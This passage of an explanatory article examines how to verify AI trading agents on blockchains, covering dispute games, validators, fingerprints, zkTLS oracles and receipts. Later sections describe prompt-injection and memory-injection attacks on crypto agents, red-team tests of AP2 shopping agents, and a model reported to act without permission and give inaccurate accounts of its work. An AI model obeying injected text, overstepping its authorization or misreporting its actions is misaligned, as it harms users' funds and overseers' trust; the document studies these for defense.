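Each round halves the number of remaining steps, so 30 rounds reduce 2³⁰ steps to one. The contract receives that step's instruction and the pieces of memory the instruction uses, and checks them against the agreed root. In opML's memory tree, checking each piece requires 27 neighboring hashes. The contract then runs the instruction and computes the next root. If the result differs from the provider's root, the provider loses its stake.

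Lying during the rounds doesn't help the provider, because the remaining range always begins with a state that both sides accept and ends with one they dispute. So if the challenger's states are all correct, the final step must lead from a correct state to a wrong one.

With two transactions per round, the base charges for all 60 transactions add up to 60 × 21,000 = 1.26 million gas, or about 13 cents at November's prices, not counting storage and the final step. The dispute takes 12 minutes even if both sides always respond in the next available block. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one round.

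Memory is a bigger obstacle. The tree covers 4 gibibytes, but the 7-billion-weight language model that Conway and colleagues use as an example takes up about 26 gigabytes. They therefore split a dispute into phases, so that most of the computation can run at nearly normal speed and only a small part needs the slow instruction-by-instruction version.

### Waiting for a challenge

Challengers need time to notice a result, recompute it and get a transaction onto the chain, even if someone tries to block it. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) gives seven days as the typical waiting period. If Alice's wallet waited that long, a swap made on the third day would become final on the tenth, three days after her grant expired.

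The wallet could instead make the swap immediately and use the provider's stake to compensate Alice if a challenge succeeds. The contract can't reverse the trade, so the stake has to cover her possible loss. With a seven-day challenge period, almost all of the week's trades could be open to challenge at once, so the stake should be close to 1,400 USDC. A provider with a thousand such customers would need a stake of about 1.4 million USDC if it could cheat all of them before anyone noticed.

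The main advantage is that one honest challenger is enough, even if every other participant colludes with the provider, because the contract decides the final step itself. But the honest challenger has to check the results. If a check costs c, the reward for exposing a false result is R and the provider cheats with probability p, checking pays only when p × R is greater than c. With a cost of 1 cent and a reward of $100, it pays only if the provider cheats more than once in 10,000 results. A provider that cheats less often may go unchecked, although Alice could check results herself.

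*Fortytwo* (2025), which proposes a rival network, reports that a service using this method has run millions of inferences with no successful attacks. This is some evidence that the stakes work, but a false result that nobody checks looks the same as a correct one.

Challengers also need the weights, the prompt and the intermediate values. If the weights are secret, outsiders can't challenge anything, and if Alice wants to hide her trading instructions, she can't show them to every potential challenger. Trusted hardware can keep both secret. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* proposes combining hardware with dispute games. A contract could then act immediately on the hardware's signature, with a stake held in reserve in case somebody has extracted the key.

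### Why different processors must agree

Bisection assumes that two honest people who run the same model get exactly the same bits, but on ordinary GPUs they often don't. A standard 32-bit floating-point number can't represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged. The order of operations therefore matters:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

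A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on its design, its software and the timing of its parts. Each addition is rounded, so a different order can change the result slightly, even between two runs on the same GPU. In a dispute, bisection would find the first step where two honest parties rounded differently, and whoever didn't match the contract's arithmetic would lose their stake.

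Conway and colleagues fix the seed for random choices and replace normal floating-point arithmetic with quantized numbers and with software that rounds identically on every machine. This software is slower than the processor's own floating-point circuits. Everyone must also use the same version, since an update that changes a single rounding step could make an honest result punishable.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) accepts small differences instead. Its system divides the model into operators, such as matrix products, and narrows a dispute down to one of them. It then applies one of two tests. The first calculates the largest rounding error that the arithmetic standard permits. It never rejects honest work, but up to 2.4% of attacks designed to exploit the permitted error succeeded on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. The second uses differences measured on four types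 of GPU, which for language models are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the calculated errors. It stopped every attack and rejected no honest result, even when the limits were three times as wide.

This adds only 0.3% to the time the model takes to answer, but the stricter test again relies on a majority vote, this time by a committee that reruns the disputed operator. Alice therefore needs an honest majority on the committee as well as an honest challenger. Also, when "buy" and "wait" are almost equally likely, both answers may fall within the tolerance.

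### Re-execution by staked validators

Several validators (people or companies that have each deposited a stake) could also rerun every request before the wallet acts. If a majority signs the same output, the wallet makes the swap. Checking five signatures takes about 15,000 gas, and the delay is little more than the time a majority takes to rerun the request and sign.

Suppose 20% of all validators collude, and the contract picks a committee at random from a large pool.

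| Rule | Chance that the colluders can approve a false result |
|---|---|
| Three of five must agree | 5.8% |
| Six of eleven must agree | 1.2% |
| All five must agree | 0.03% |

Requiring unanimity protects best against false results, but it lets any single validator block Alice's swap. If 20% of validators collude, 67% of five-member committees would contain at least one colluder. A wallet could let a majority approve small swaps and require unanimity for large ones.

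The stakes must also be large enough to deter bribery. If the provider can bribe three of five validators, it profits from cheating whenever the gain exceeds the bribes needed to compensate them for risking their stakes. Validators could also save money by copying somebody else's answer. To prevent this, each one can publish a commitment to its answer and reveal the answer only after all the others have committed. But this doesn't help if one company secretly runs several validators and computes the answer once for all of them.

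Using five validators takes five times the computation, which is a lot for large models but still far less than generating a proof requires. Adding independent operators makes it harder to get a false result accepted, but it also means more people can see Alice's prompt and could leak it. Honest validators will disagree unless they use deterministic software or allow a tolerance like TAO's.

### Fingerprints of a model's work

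As a model processes text, its layers produce long lists of numbers called hidden states. Changing the model, prompt or numerical precision alters these numbers far more than changing the GPU does, so a fingerprint of them can make an answer easier to check later. *TOPLOC* (2025) stores only the k largest values and their positions as the fingerprint.

Suppose a hidden state has six numbers, 0.1, 7.2, −0.4, 5.9, 0.3 and 0.2, and k is 2, so the fingerprint contains 7.2 at position 2 and 5.9 at position 4. If a checker with another GPU gets 7.21 and 5.9 at the same positions, the fingerprint matches. If a smaller model had produced the answer, the checker might find 3.1 at position 2. Computers store a number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. 7.2 is 1.8 × 2² and 7.21 is 1.8025 × 2², so they have the same exponent and slightly different mantissas.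 3.1 is 1.55 × 2¹, so its exponent is different. TOPLOC counts the exponents that differ and calculates the mean and median difference between the mantissas where the exponents agree. The fingerprint passes if all three results are below set thresholds.

To save space, TOPLOC encodes the values as a polynomial that passes through them at the stored positions. The checker evaluates the polynomial at the positions of its own largest values. Where those positions differ from the stored ones, the results are more or less arbitrary and count as mismatches.

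*TOPLOC* reports no false alarms and no missed changes in its tests of altered models, prompts and precision, but the number of tests was limited, so the true error rates could be above zero. Even 1,000 tests without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, an honest provider with 1,000 checked calls a day would face about three false accusations daily. Raising the thresholds would reduce these but let more small changes through. The rate could also be higher on hardware or models outside the tests.

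The checker can process the finished text in a single pass, as in zkAgent, so checking is faster than generating the answer. But the checker still has to run the model, which a smart contract can't do. The contract would need a signed result from someone who has run it, and that result could be stored in a record such as ERC-8004's validation registry.

The fingerprint alone also does not fully establish the fourth claim. The operator could type in "swap 150 USDC for ether", run this text through the stated model and store the resulting hidden states. The fingerprint would be genuine because the model processed the text, even though it did not generate it. The checker can detect this by also confirming that the model would have chosen each token, which again requires a known seed if the choice is random.

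### The methods compared

| Method | What it shows | Whom Alice must trust | Delay | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of inference | The committed weights produced the output from the input | The designers and auditors of the proof system | Minutes for small models, possibly days for large ones | The highest of the five | The circuit lacks a constraint, or someone breaks the proof system |
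| Trusted hardware | A measured program signed the output | The manufacturer and whoever guards the machine | Almost none after registration | Often 1 to 20% of throughput, plus about 4 to 13 million gas per direct check | Someone extracts an attestation key from any accepted machine |
| Optimistic verification | Nobody has successfully challenged the output | At least one challenger who checks and can reach the chain | Typically seven days | One normal run, plus a rerun per challenger | Nobody checks, or the stake is too small |
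| Staked re-execution | Enough validators signed the same output | A majority of the committee | About one normal run | One run per validator | A majority colludes or copies |
| Fingerprint | The model processed this text, within a tolerance | Whoever reruns the model and sets the thresholds | One pass through the model | Little for the provider, one pass for the checker | The operator wrote the text, or a change stays below the thresholds |

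## Inputs, actions and omissions outside the chain

On the third day, Alice's agent reads on a news site that two companies are about to merge, and decides to swap 150 USDC for ether. A proof of inference can show that the model made this decision from the text of the article, but not where the text came from. A contract can't open the page to check, so it needs an oracle, which *πCreds* (2026) defines as a system that relays online data with guarantees of its origin and integrity.

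### Why a recorded web session is not evidence

The agent connects to the news site through TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind web addresses that start with "https". The site's server identifies itself with a certificate, then the server and the agent agree on secret keys that both use to encrypt and authenticate messages. The agent can verify that the article came from the server, because nobody else has the keys and the agent didn't write it. An outsider can't verify this, because the agent's operator could have used the same keys to forge any article. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026), a post by the developers of a tool for this problem, compares a recording of such a session to a screenshot of a bank balance.

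News sites could solve the problem by signing their pages. *DECO* (2019) objects that this would be costly to introduce and would let each site restrict what its users can prove. It instead adds a second party to the session, and systems that follow this approach are now known as zkTLS. In outline, they work like this:

1. The agent and a notary set up the connection together, so that each holds only part of the keys. To the news server, it looks like an ordinary connection.
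2. They encrypt the request jointly through two-party computation, without showing each other their secret data.
3. The agent receives the encrypted page and commits to it before it has the notary's part of the keys, so it can't substitute a different page.
4. The agent decrypts the page. The notary signs the commitment without having seen the text.
5. The agent reveals all or part of the page and proves that it matches the commitment.

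The zero-knowledge proof in the last step lets the agent hide things like the password for Alice's news subscription, but it doesn't prove that the session took place. The notary knows that it did, but everyone else has to trust that the notary didn't collude with the agent's operator to invent it. Since a contract can't take part in a TLS session, it can only check the notary's signature. TLSNotary therefore says that its tool alone does not solve the oracle problem.

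### Notaries and proxies

Alice's wallet could require signatures from, say, three of five independent notaries, so a dishonest operator would have to corrupt three of them. But each notary needs its own session, and a news page may change or show different advertisements between sessions, so the wallet should compare only the article's text. Splitting one notary's role among several parties would avoid the repeated sessions. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one way to run a notary, but the TLSNotary project says it is not yet practical.

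In a simpler design, the second party is a proxy that passes encrypted messages between the agent and the server and keeps a copy. The agent later reveals the key for the server's reply, and the proxy checks that its copy decrypts to the article. Luo, Jia and colleagues calculate in *Proxying Is Enough* (2025) that this cuts running time by 60 to 90% in common cases where the proxy is allowed to see the reply, such as a public news article.

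The proxy design has a weakness because TLS encryption lets someone who knows the key construct a ciphertext that decrypts to one message under that key and a different message under another. If the agent could get the server to send such a ciphertext, it could give the proxy the wrong key, and the proxy would decrypt the wrong message. Luo and colleagues prove that the variable padding in HTTPS messages prevents this attack, but some other protocols that use TLS remain exposed.

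Proxy designs also assume that nobody can tamper with the connection between the proxy and the server. The agent has the complete keys during the session, so an operator who could intercept that connection could insert its own article. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, recommends two-party computation for high-stakes uses. A third option is to run the oracle in trusted hardware, which means trusting the manufacturer and whoever guards the machine instead.

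### What an authenticated page shows

The wallet can verify at most that a server with a certificate for this domain sent this text. The report of the merger may still be false, either because the journalist was wrong or because somebody broke into the site. The certificate shows only who controls the domain, so an operator could register a domain that sounds like a newspaper and publish the article there. Alice can prevent this by listing the permitted domains in her mandate.

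An operator can also mislead the wallet with a genuine excerpt. If the page says "Both companies denied that they have agreed to merge", the agent could reveal only "they have agreed to merge". It could also post a comment under an article and reveal only the comment. Both excerpts would match the notary's commitment. Alice can prevent this by fixing in advance the program that extracts the article from the page. Grigor and colleagues' Agent Identity Document similarly contains hashes of the programs that build each request and read each reply.

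The researchers tested their system, VET, on a trading agent much like Alice's. The agent fetches prices through a proxy in trusted hardware and asks Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 for a decision in a notarized session. An authenticated decision took 5.8 seconds on average, versus 4.2 seconds when the model's reply also came through the proxy. Long conversations are slower because each request repeats everything so far. By the 32nd message, notarized calls to five models took about two to eight times as long as direct calls. The researchers' own notary could handle up to 64 kilobytes in each direction per session, and many news pages are larger than that.

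Notarizing the call to the model takes less computation but gives Alice weaker evidence for the fourth claim. It shows that the provider's server returned the order to swap 150 USDC in reply to this prompt, but not which model the provider ran. This may be enough if Alice trusts the model's provider and worries only about the agent's operator. The prompt has to be fixed in advance, because otherwise the operator could write an order and ask the model to repeat it.

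### From an approved request to an executed one

Suppose Alice also lets her agent email her accountant about each trade. The agent proves that it may email the accountant "Bought ether for 150 USDC", then emails Alice's complete trading history to a stranger. The proof remains valid. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández explain that a circuit checks a commitment to the intended request when the agent generates the proof. It has no access to the program that later carries out the request, so it can't constrain what that program does.

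For the swap, a guard contract avoids this problem by making the same call it checked. The closest equivalent for bookkeeping would be for the service itself to check the proof, using a commitment it computes from the request it received. Alice would have to trust the service to do this because she can't see its program run.

| | On-chain swap | Email | Call to a private service |
|---|---|---|---|
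| Who can see the executed request | Anyone | The mail providers and the recipient | The service |
| Who can refuse an unapproved request | The guard contract | A mail server that checks approvals | The service, if it checks approvals |
| Evidence afterwards | The transaction and its effects on the chain | The providers' records and the recipient's copy | The service's records or a signed receipt |

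Using one proof for a whole plan saves proving time, but as Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández note, it becomes more important to tie the approved plan to what the agent then does. An agent with approval for a ten-step plan can depart from it at any step.

Bucci and colleagues describe a deployed system that signed the permissions and the request separately. An attacker attached a different request to a valid set of permissions. The developers fixed this by having one signature cover both. The service can use such a signature to check which request belongs to the permissions, but the signature doesn't show what the service did after receiving the request.

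### Signed execution receipts

A receipt could supply this missing evidence, but its value depends on who signs it. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the agent's runtime, the program that carries out the model's tool calls, signs a receipt containing the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. The model doesn't have the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt for a tool call that never happened. But the operator controls the runtime and can sign false receipts. The same secret key also creates and checks each signature, so a contract could check receipts only if the key were public, and then anyone could forge them.

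Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving the request sign the receipt instead. With Alice's bookkeeping service, his protocol, Sello, would work as follows:

1. The agent presents an authorization token that contains Alice's public encryption key. The token issuer's signature prevents the agent from replacing this key.
2. The service carries out or refuses the request. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
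3. It encrypts the receipt so that only Alice can read it, signs it and publishes it in an append-only public log.
4. Alice searches the log for the token's hash, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

A receipt is 467 bytes, and creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds in Figuera's tests, not counting the time to send it to a real log. The agent's operator can't forge a receipt without the service's key. If the service's key leaks and the service revokes it, Alice rejects receipts that entered the log after the revocation. She relies on the log's time because a thief with the key could put any date in the receipt.

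The receipt is still only the service's attestation. A mail server can sign a statement that it accepted a message, but not that the accountant read it. A service that colludes with the operator can sign a receipt for something that never happened. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several services involved in the same action, but this doesn't help when the action involves only one service.

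To find out whether the agent did what the policy check approved, Alice also has to match each receipt with an approval. Sello's receipts refer to the authorization token, but one token may cover hundreds of requests. The hash of the input would match the approved request only if both systems encode requests in exactly the same way. Sello allows extra fields, so a service could solve this by adding the approved request's commitment to the receipt.

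Even a perfect receipt arrives after the action, so it can help Alice complain about a leaked trading history but can't recall the email. For now she is unlikely to get a receipt, because Figuera reports that no services use Sello in 2026 and acknowledges that they have little incentive to start.

A missing receipt also doesn't show that nothing happened. The agent may have used a service that issues no receipts, or the log may have returned ten of Alice's receipts and withheld ten others. The ten it returned would still pass every check. Alice could download the entire log or have services publish in several logs, but neither would reveal an action that has no receipt.

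### Two hundred runs and one proof

The operator can also leave out runs of the model. Suppose it can choose the seed, and the purchase it wants again appears in only 2% of runs. If it tries 200 seeds, the probability that at least one run produces the purchase is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98.2%

The operator submits that run and deletes the other 199. It needs to generate only one proof, so the extra runs add little computation. Every check passes, but Alice gets a decision that the model would normally reach one time in fifty.

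Better proofs of single runs don't show whether an operator has withheld other runs. Wang and colleagues cover an agent's model and tools in one proof, but that proof covers only one transcript. Grigor and colleagues count an output as authentic if at least one valid run contains it, and acknowledge that a malicious operator can choose which outputs to reveal.

Even if the operator has to commit to a seed in advance, it can still try different articles. With 20 articles to choose from and a 2% chance for each, it would get the purchase with a probability of 33%. Alice's mandate therefore has to fix everything that could affect the output:

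- **The input:** the top article on a named page at nine o'clock, extracted by a stated program.
- **The model and prompt:** a commitment to the weights and a hash of the instructions.
- **The seed:** H(r, B, d), where r is a secret number the operator committed to before the grant began, B is a random value published at nine o'clock, and d is the day.
- **The number of decisions:** one a day. If the wallet has no valid decision by half past nine, it doesn't trade.

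The value B can come from a randomness beacon, a service in which several organizations jointly publish random numbers at set times. The operator can't predict B, so it can't choose r to suit itself. Without the secret r, the seed would depend only on public values, and if the weights were also public, anyone could calculate Alice's trade and buy ether before her.

The operator is now back to a 2% chance of a purchase each day. Over seven days, the chance of at least one purchase is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%, the same as for an honest operator.

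The operator can still look at the result and withhold it, claiming that its server was down. This lets it block a trade but not choose one. The rules must not allow a retry with a new seed after a failure, because each false outage would then give the operator another chance at the result it wants. With two retries, its chance of getting that result on a given day would rise from 2% to 5.9%. Alice could require a deposit that the operator loses if it misses the deadline, but an honest operator could then also lose its deposit because of a real outage.

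The wallet also has to reject old material. Grigor and colleagues note that an operator can replay old proofs in their system, and suggest using timestamps or randomness beacons to prevent this. If the agent includes B in its request to the news server, the notarized session can't be older than B. If the agent then posts a hash of the session on the chain, the session can't be newer than the block containing that hash. Together, these limits place the session within perhaps a few minutes.

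### Undisclosed keys and accounts

These rules apply to one agent key. The chain contains every swap that Alice's wallet has made, so she can rule out omissions for this wallet, but she can't rule out that the operator has other wallets. Anyone can create a key offline without leaving a trace, and no proof can show that a person has no other keys.

With a second account, the operator can trade ahead of Alice's purchases, as a thief with her agent key could. It can also select among agents instead of runs. Suppose it registers 200 trading agents that predict at random whether the price of ether will rise or fall each day. Each agent has a 1 in 128 chance of being right seven days in a row, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

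1 − (127/128)²⁰⁰ ≈ 79%

The operator can show Alice this agent's record, with fixed inputs, fixed seeds and valid proofs for all seven days, and not mention the other 199. If all 200 were registered in AgentBook under the same person, Alice could find them. But the operator doesn't have to register them, and could also use other people's registrations.

Receipts have the same gap. Alice searches Sello's log using the hash of a token she knows about, so she won't find the receipt if the agent uses a token she doesn't know about. Bucci and colleagues describe a related "shadow delegate" problem, in which an authorized agent gets another program to act for the user without permission. The audit log shows only normal activity by the authorized agent.

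Limits on what Alice wants to protect are therefore safer than limits on the agent. Her wallet rejects unregistered keys, so an undisclosed key can't spend her USDC. A bookkeeping service could similarly accept only tokens Alice has listed. But these limits don't protect information the agent has already read, such as her trading plans, because an operator can send a copy from any account.

### Whether a proof can show that no human steered the agent

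Most of the evidence discussed so far is meant to show that a human authorized the agent. Sometimes the other party instead wants evidence that an AI made a decision without a human steering it. For example, people may invest in a fund because an AI supposedly chooses its trades. Grigor and colleagues report that developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

They call the property that investors would want "host-independent autonomy". It requires that every output an outsider sees can be authenticated, and that the operator can't significantly influence decisions through hidden means like timing or suppression. Their system doesn't achieve this, and they leave it to future work.

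A proof of inference with fixed inputs and a fixed seed comes close to establishing a narrower claim, that nobody could change the decision after a certain time except by withholding it. People can still influence the decision before that time. If the prompt contains "Buy ether whatever the news says", a human has made the decision, even though the model produces the order and nobody intervenes during the run. The hash of a secret prompt doesn't reveal such an instruction, so investors would have to read the prompt. They would also have to consider whether someone had trained the model to favor certain trades.

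Autonomy is hard to judge without such evidence, as on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) estimates it from the time between posts. Many agents wake up on a schedule, for example every four hours, so regular posting suggests that no human is prompting them. Li measures regularity by dividing the standard deviation of the intervals by their mean. Intervals of four, four and four hours give 0, while one, one and ten hours give a value above 1. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classifies 15.3% as autonomous (below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (above 1), leaving 29.9% unclear.

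A 44-hour outage tested the method, because every agent needed a human to log it in again afterwards. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that irregular agents had more attentive owners, but not that the owners wrote or requested the posts. Li also found no significant relation between an agent's timing and signs of human involvement in its text, and points out that an operator can have an agent post advertisements on a regular schedule, so human-directed posts can look autonomous. The method may give a rough estimate for a whole platform, but it can't establish whether a single agent is autonomous.

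*When Agents Talk* (2026) finds that Moltbook's agents are not fully autonomous, because people write the configuration files that shape what the agents believe, how they communicate and which topics they discuss.

A signature from the agent's key wouldn't settle the question either. According to Li, a security flaw let people post as any agent on Moltbook. Requiring signatures would have stopped strangers, but not an operator with access to their own agent's key. Keeping the key in trusted hardware that signs only the model's outputs would stop the operator from typing in posts, but the operator could still write the prompt.

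A platform could instead set a task that only an AI can solve quickly enough. But a person can have an AI solve it and then write the post themselves, just as an agent can use a World ID that a person obtained at an Orb.

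## Why an authorized action can still be wrong

Suppose Alice wants her agent to act on news about more than ether, so she signs a new mandate that lets it buy any token on the exchange. The other limits stay the same. On the fourth day, the agent reads on one of her permitted news sites that a large company is about to adopt a little-known token, so it swaps 180 USDC for that token. The report is false, and the token's inventor planted it.

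On many blockchain exchanges, anyone can open a market by depositing two tokens in a pool, and a formula keeps the product of the two amounts constant. The inventor has deposited 1,000,000 tokens and 100 USDC, so the product is 100 million. Alice's payment raises the pool to 280 USDC. Ignoring fees, the pool must keep 100,000,000 / 280 ≈ 357,143 tokens, and Alice receives the other 642,857. The inventor then withdraws everything in the pool, including Alice's 180 USDC, and nobody else wants to buy her tokens. Setting a minimum number of tokens in the request wouldn't have helped, because Alice received exactly what the exchange quoted.

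| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A real person holds the credential | Alice enrolled herself, and her World ID proof is valid | Holds |
| 2. She gave authority to this agent key | The key that signed the request is the one in her mandate | Holds |
| 3. The swap lies within her grant | 180 is less than 200, and the exchange, recipient and date match | Holds |
| 4. The stated model produced it from the stated inputs | A proof of inference covers the model and the article's text, and a notary signed for the text's origin | Holds |
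| 5. The swap serves what she wanted | None | Fails |

A better circuit couldn't catch this with the same data. If the article were true and the token's price later tripled, the agent would have read the same text, and the wallet would have received the same request and proofs. A smart contract always gives the same result for the same data, so it has to allow the swap in both cases or refuse it in both. More data would distinguish some of these cases. For example, the wallet could refuse tokens less than a month old, but then the inventor could wait a month.

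### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described an early version of this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company that rented out computer time offered its users a compiler, and users could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory where it recorded usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. One user named the billing file as the output file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead, so the compiler overwrote the records.

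The compiler was a deputy for both the company and the user, and it used the company's permission to write to a file the user had named. Hardy's remedy was capabilities, which combine the name of a thing with the permission to use it. With capabilities, the user would have had to pass the compiler one for the output file, and no user had one for the billing file.

Alice's agent is also a deputy, because it gets its spending authority from her and much of its information from strangers. Its problem is harder to fix than the compiler's. The compiler received the file name separately, so its programmers could have made it check whose permission applied. A language model receives Alice's instructions, the article and its own earlier notes as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in the model reliably prevents it from following text in the article as if it were an instruction. Attackers exploit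 this through prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it in order to change its behavior.

Capabilities wouldn't stop the hoax either, because the agent only used permissions that Alice had given it. Bucci and colleagues call this "confused deputy 2.0", meaning that the authority is valid but the action is not.

### A loss without a stolen key

Bankr is a service that transfers tokens when people write to its bot on X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. One of these accounts belongs to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

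On 4 May 2026, Bankr's bot sent 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to a stranger. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) puts their value at roughly $155,000 to $200,000. The stranger had posted an order to the bot in Morse code. Grok publicly translated it, and the bot carried out the translated order. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026), the recipient reportedly sold the tokens soon afterwards. Bankr's developer said 80% of the funds had come back.

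The attack did not require a private key. The order came from the account that controlled the wallet, so a check of the sender would have correctly confirmed its origin. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) similarly attributes the loss to the way the AI interpreted text rather than to a flaw in a smart contract.

Parts of the reconstruction are uncertain because CryptoSlate could not examine the original message, which is no longer online. The attacker also reportedly sent the wallet a membership token beforehand, which seems to have expanded what the wallet could transfer.

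An earlier version of the bot ignored Grok's replies for this reason, but the developers didn't carry this protection over when they rewrote the bot. A mandate like Alice's would also have stopped the transfer, because it fixes the recipient. The case is good evidence that one program can treat another's text as an order, but weaker evidence about agents with narrow limits.

### Manipulated memory

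Agents act on their own records as well as on what they have just read. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, studied ElizaOS, a framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Bots built with it managed over $25 million. The researchers connected an agent to X and an Ethereum wallet, then posted a reply on X asking it to send them 0.001 ether. The agent sent it, first on a test network and then with real money. Marking all text from X as untrusted data stopped this simple attack.

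This defense failed when the researchers attacked the agent's memory instead. ElizaOS stores conversations with all users, on all platforms, in one database and gives them to the model as context. The researchers planted a fake conversation in this database through the chat platform Discord. When a user later asked the agent on X to transfer ether, the agent sent it to the address the researchers had planted.

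Patlan and colleagues write an agent's context as

c = (p, d, k, h)

where p is the user's prompt, d is outside data, k is fixed knowledge and h is the history. Ordinary prompt injection changes p or d, whereas memory injection changes h. A proof of inference would have to cover all four, and it would be just as valid for a false history. Signing each entry with its source would let the agent see that the entry came from a stranger on Discord, but the model would still have to treat it accordingly.

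The researchers measured how often attacks succeed using a benchmark of 564 attacks and 135 multi-step tasks, such as trades, transfers and votes. They tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic with three sets of instructions, one of which required the agent to ask the user before any financial transaction. Against the strongest model, prompt injection hardly ever worked, while memory injection succeeded in 55.1% of cases. The instruction to ask first was not a reliable defense because it depended on the model following it, and a false memory can make it appear that the user has already agreed.

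The 55.1% figure may overstate the danger in practice because the benchmark inserts the false entries directly into the memory that the model receives, while some real attackers would fail to plant them. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Further training helped much more than instructions did. The researchers trained a model with 14 billion weights on about 2,200 blockchain requests with manipulated memories and 3,000 ordinary requests. The number of successful attacks then fell from 103 of 121 (85.1%) to two (1.7%). However, the test covered only single-step tasks, and most of an agent's useful work takes several steps.

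### Red-team tests of AP2

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) reports a red-team test, a deliberate attack to find weaknesses, on a shopping agent that used AP2's signed mandates. The researchers asked the agent for basketball shoes. With normal product descriptions, it never ranked an irrelevant product first in ten runs. When they manipulated one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten runs, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the user's wishes.

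In another ten runs, a malicious user tried to get other customers' data from the agent and succeeded twice. With so few runs, the true success rate could be from about 6% to 51%. None of the attacks broke a signature. The test of the first attack measured only the product ranking, so a shopper might still have noticed the wrong product before paying.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports a larger test on the unmodified sample implementation of AP2 0.2. The attacker is a merchant who can write anything in his product descriptions.

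| Effect of the merchant's text | Success rate | Does the cart match the listing? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up another user's payment methods | 90% | There is no cart yet |
| The agent builds a cart that differs from what it displayed | 56% | No |
| The agent chooses a more expensive product because of a false claim | 73.3% | Yes |

The attacks on payment methods and cart contents use hidden instructions, which developers can train a model to ignore. The attack on the product choice only makes a claim about the products, for instance that the cheaper one is no longer available, so it contains no instruction to ignore. The agent draws a reasonable conclusion from a false premise, as Alice's agent did with the hoax article.

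These rates reflect a fairly skilled attacker, because the researchers refined their wording over several rounds against an undefended agent. They are also specific to Google's inexpensive Flash-Lite models, which the sample agents use by default. The false claim worked 73.3% of the time on the newer Flash-Lite model, but only 23.3% on the older one, and it worked at least sometimes on all 17 Google models in the study. It worked only 1.2% of the time on a model from another company, so developers can apparently train models to resist it, but Louck and colleagues point out that a buyer can't verify this resistance.

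Their own defense ties each lookup of payment methods to the user's session and compares the cart with the products the agent displayed. This blocked the first two attacks in the table without false alarms. It can't block the third, because there is no discrepancy to find, so it asks the user to confirm when the agent picks the more expensive of two suitable products. If the user has set a budget, the defense skips this question, and an overpriced purchase within the budget goes through.

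Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond the Mandate* that a purchase with valid signatures may still not reflect the user's intent if someone has manipulated what the agent saw beforehand. They list 48 threats to AP2 0.2 and rate eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment, so they demonstrated these eight on their own testbed. Their analysis assumes that nobody can forge a signature and requires verifiers to enforce the user's limits, but it explicitly doesn't assume that those limits express what the user wants.

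### Overreach without an attacker

Agents can also exceed their instructions when nobody is deceiving them. OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

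Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in internal tests, the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also gave up less readily on difficult tasks, so OpenAI had to weigh persistence, which users want, against the risk of unauthorized actions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later.

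Alice's wallet would reject a 300 USDC swap from such a model, whatever the model's reasons. For actions outside the wallet, such as emails, she may have to rely on the agent's own reports, and GPT-6.1 Astra's reports weren't always accurate.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

It would be better to prove in advance that an agent will never make a bad trade, but Rice's theorem (1953) seems to rule this out. The theorem concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

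No algorithm can decide for every trading program whether it will ever buy a worthless token. If an algorithm D could, it could also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program stops on a given input. For any program P and input x, we can write a new program Q that runs P on x and then buys a worthless token. Q makes the purchase exactly when P stops, so D could decide whether P stops by checking Q. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program and input.

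The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about particular programs, and checking a single run is easier. Anyone can check a run of at most T steps by repeating it, and the check always ends. A proof of inference reduces the computation needed for this check, but it doesn't show what the model would do with any other input.

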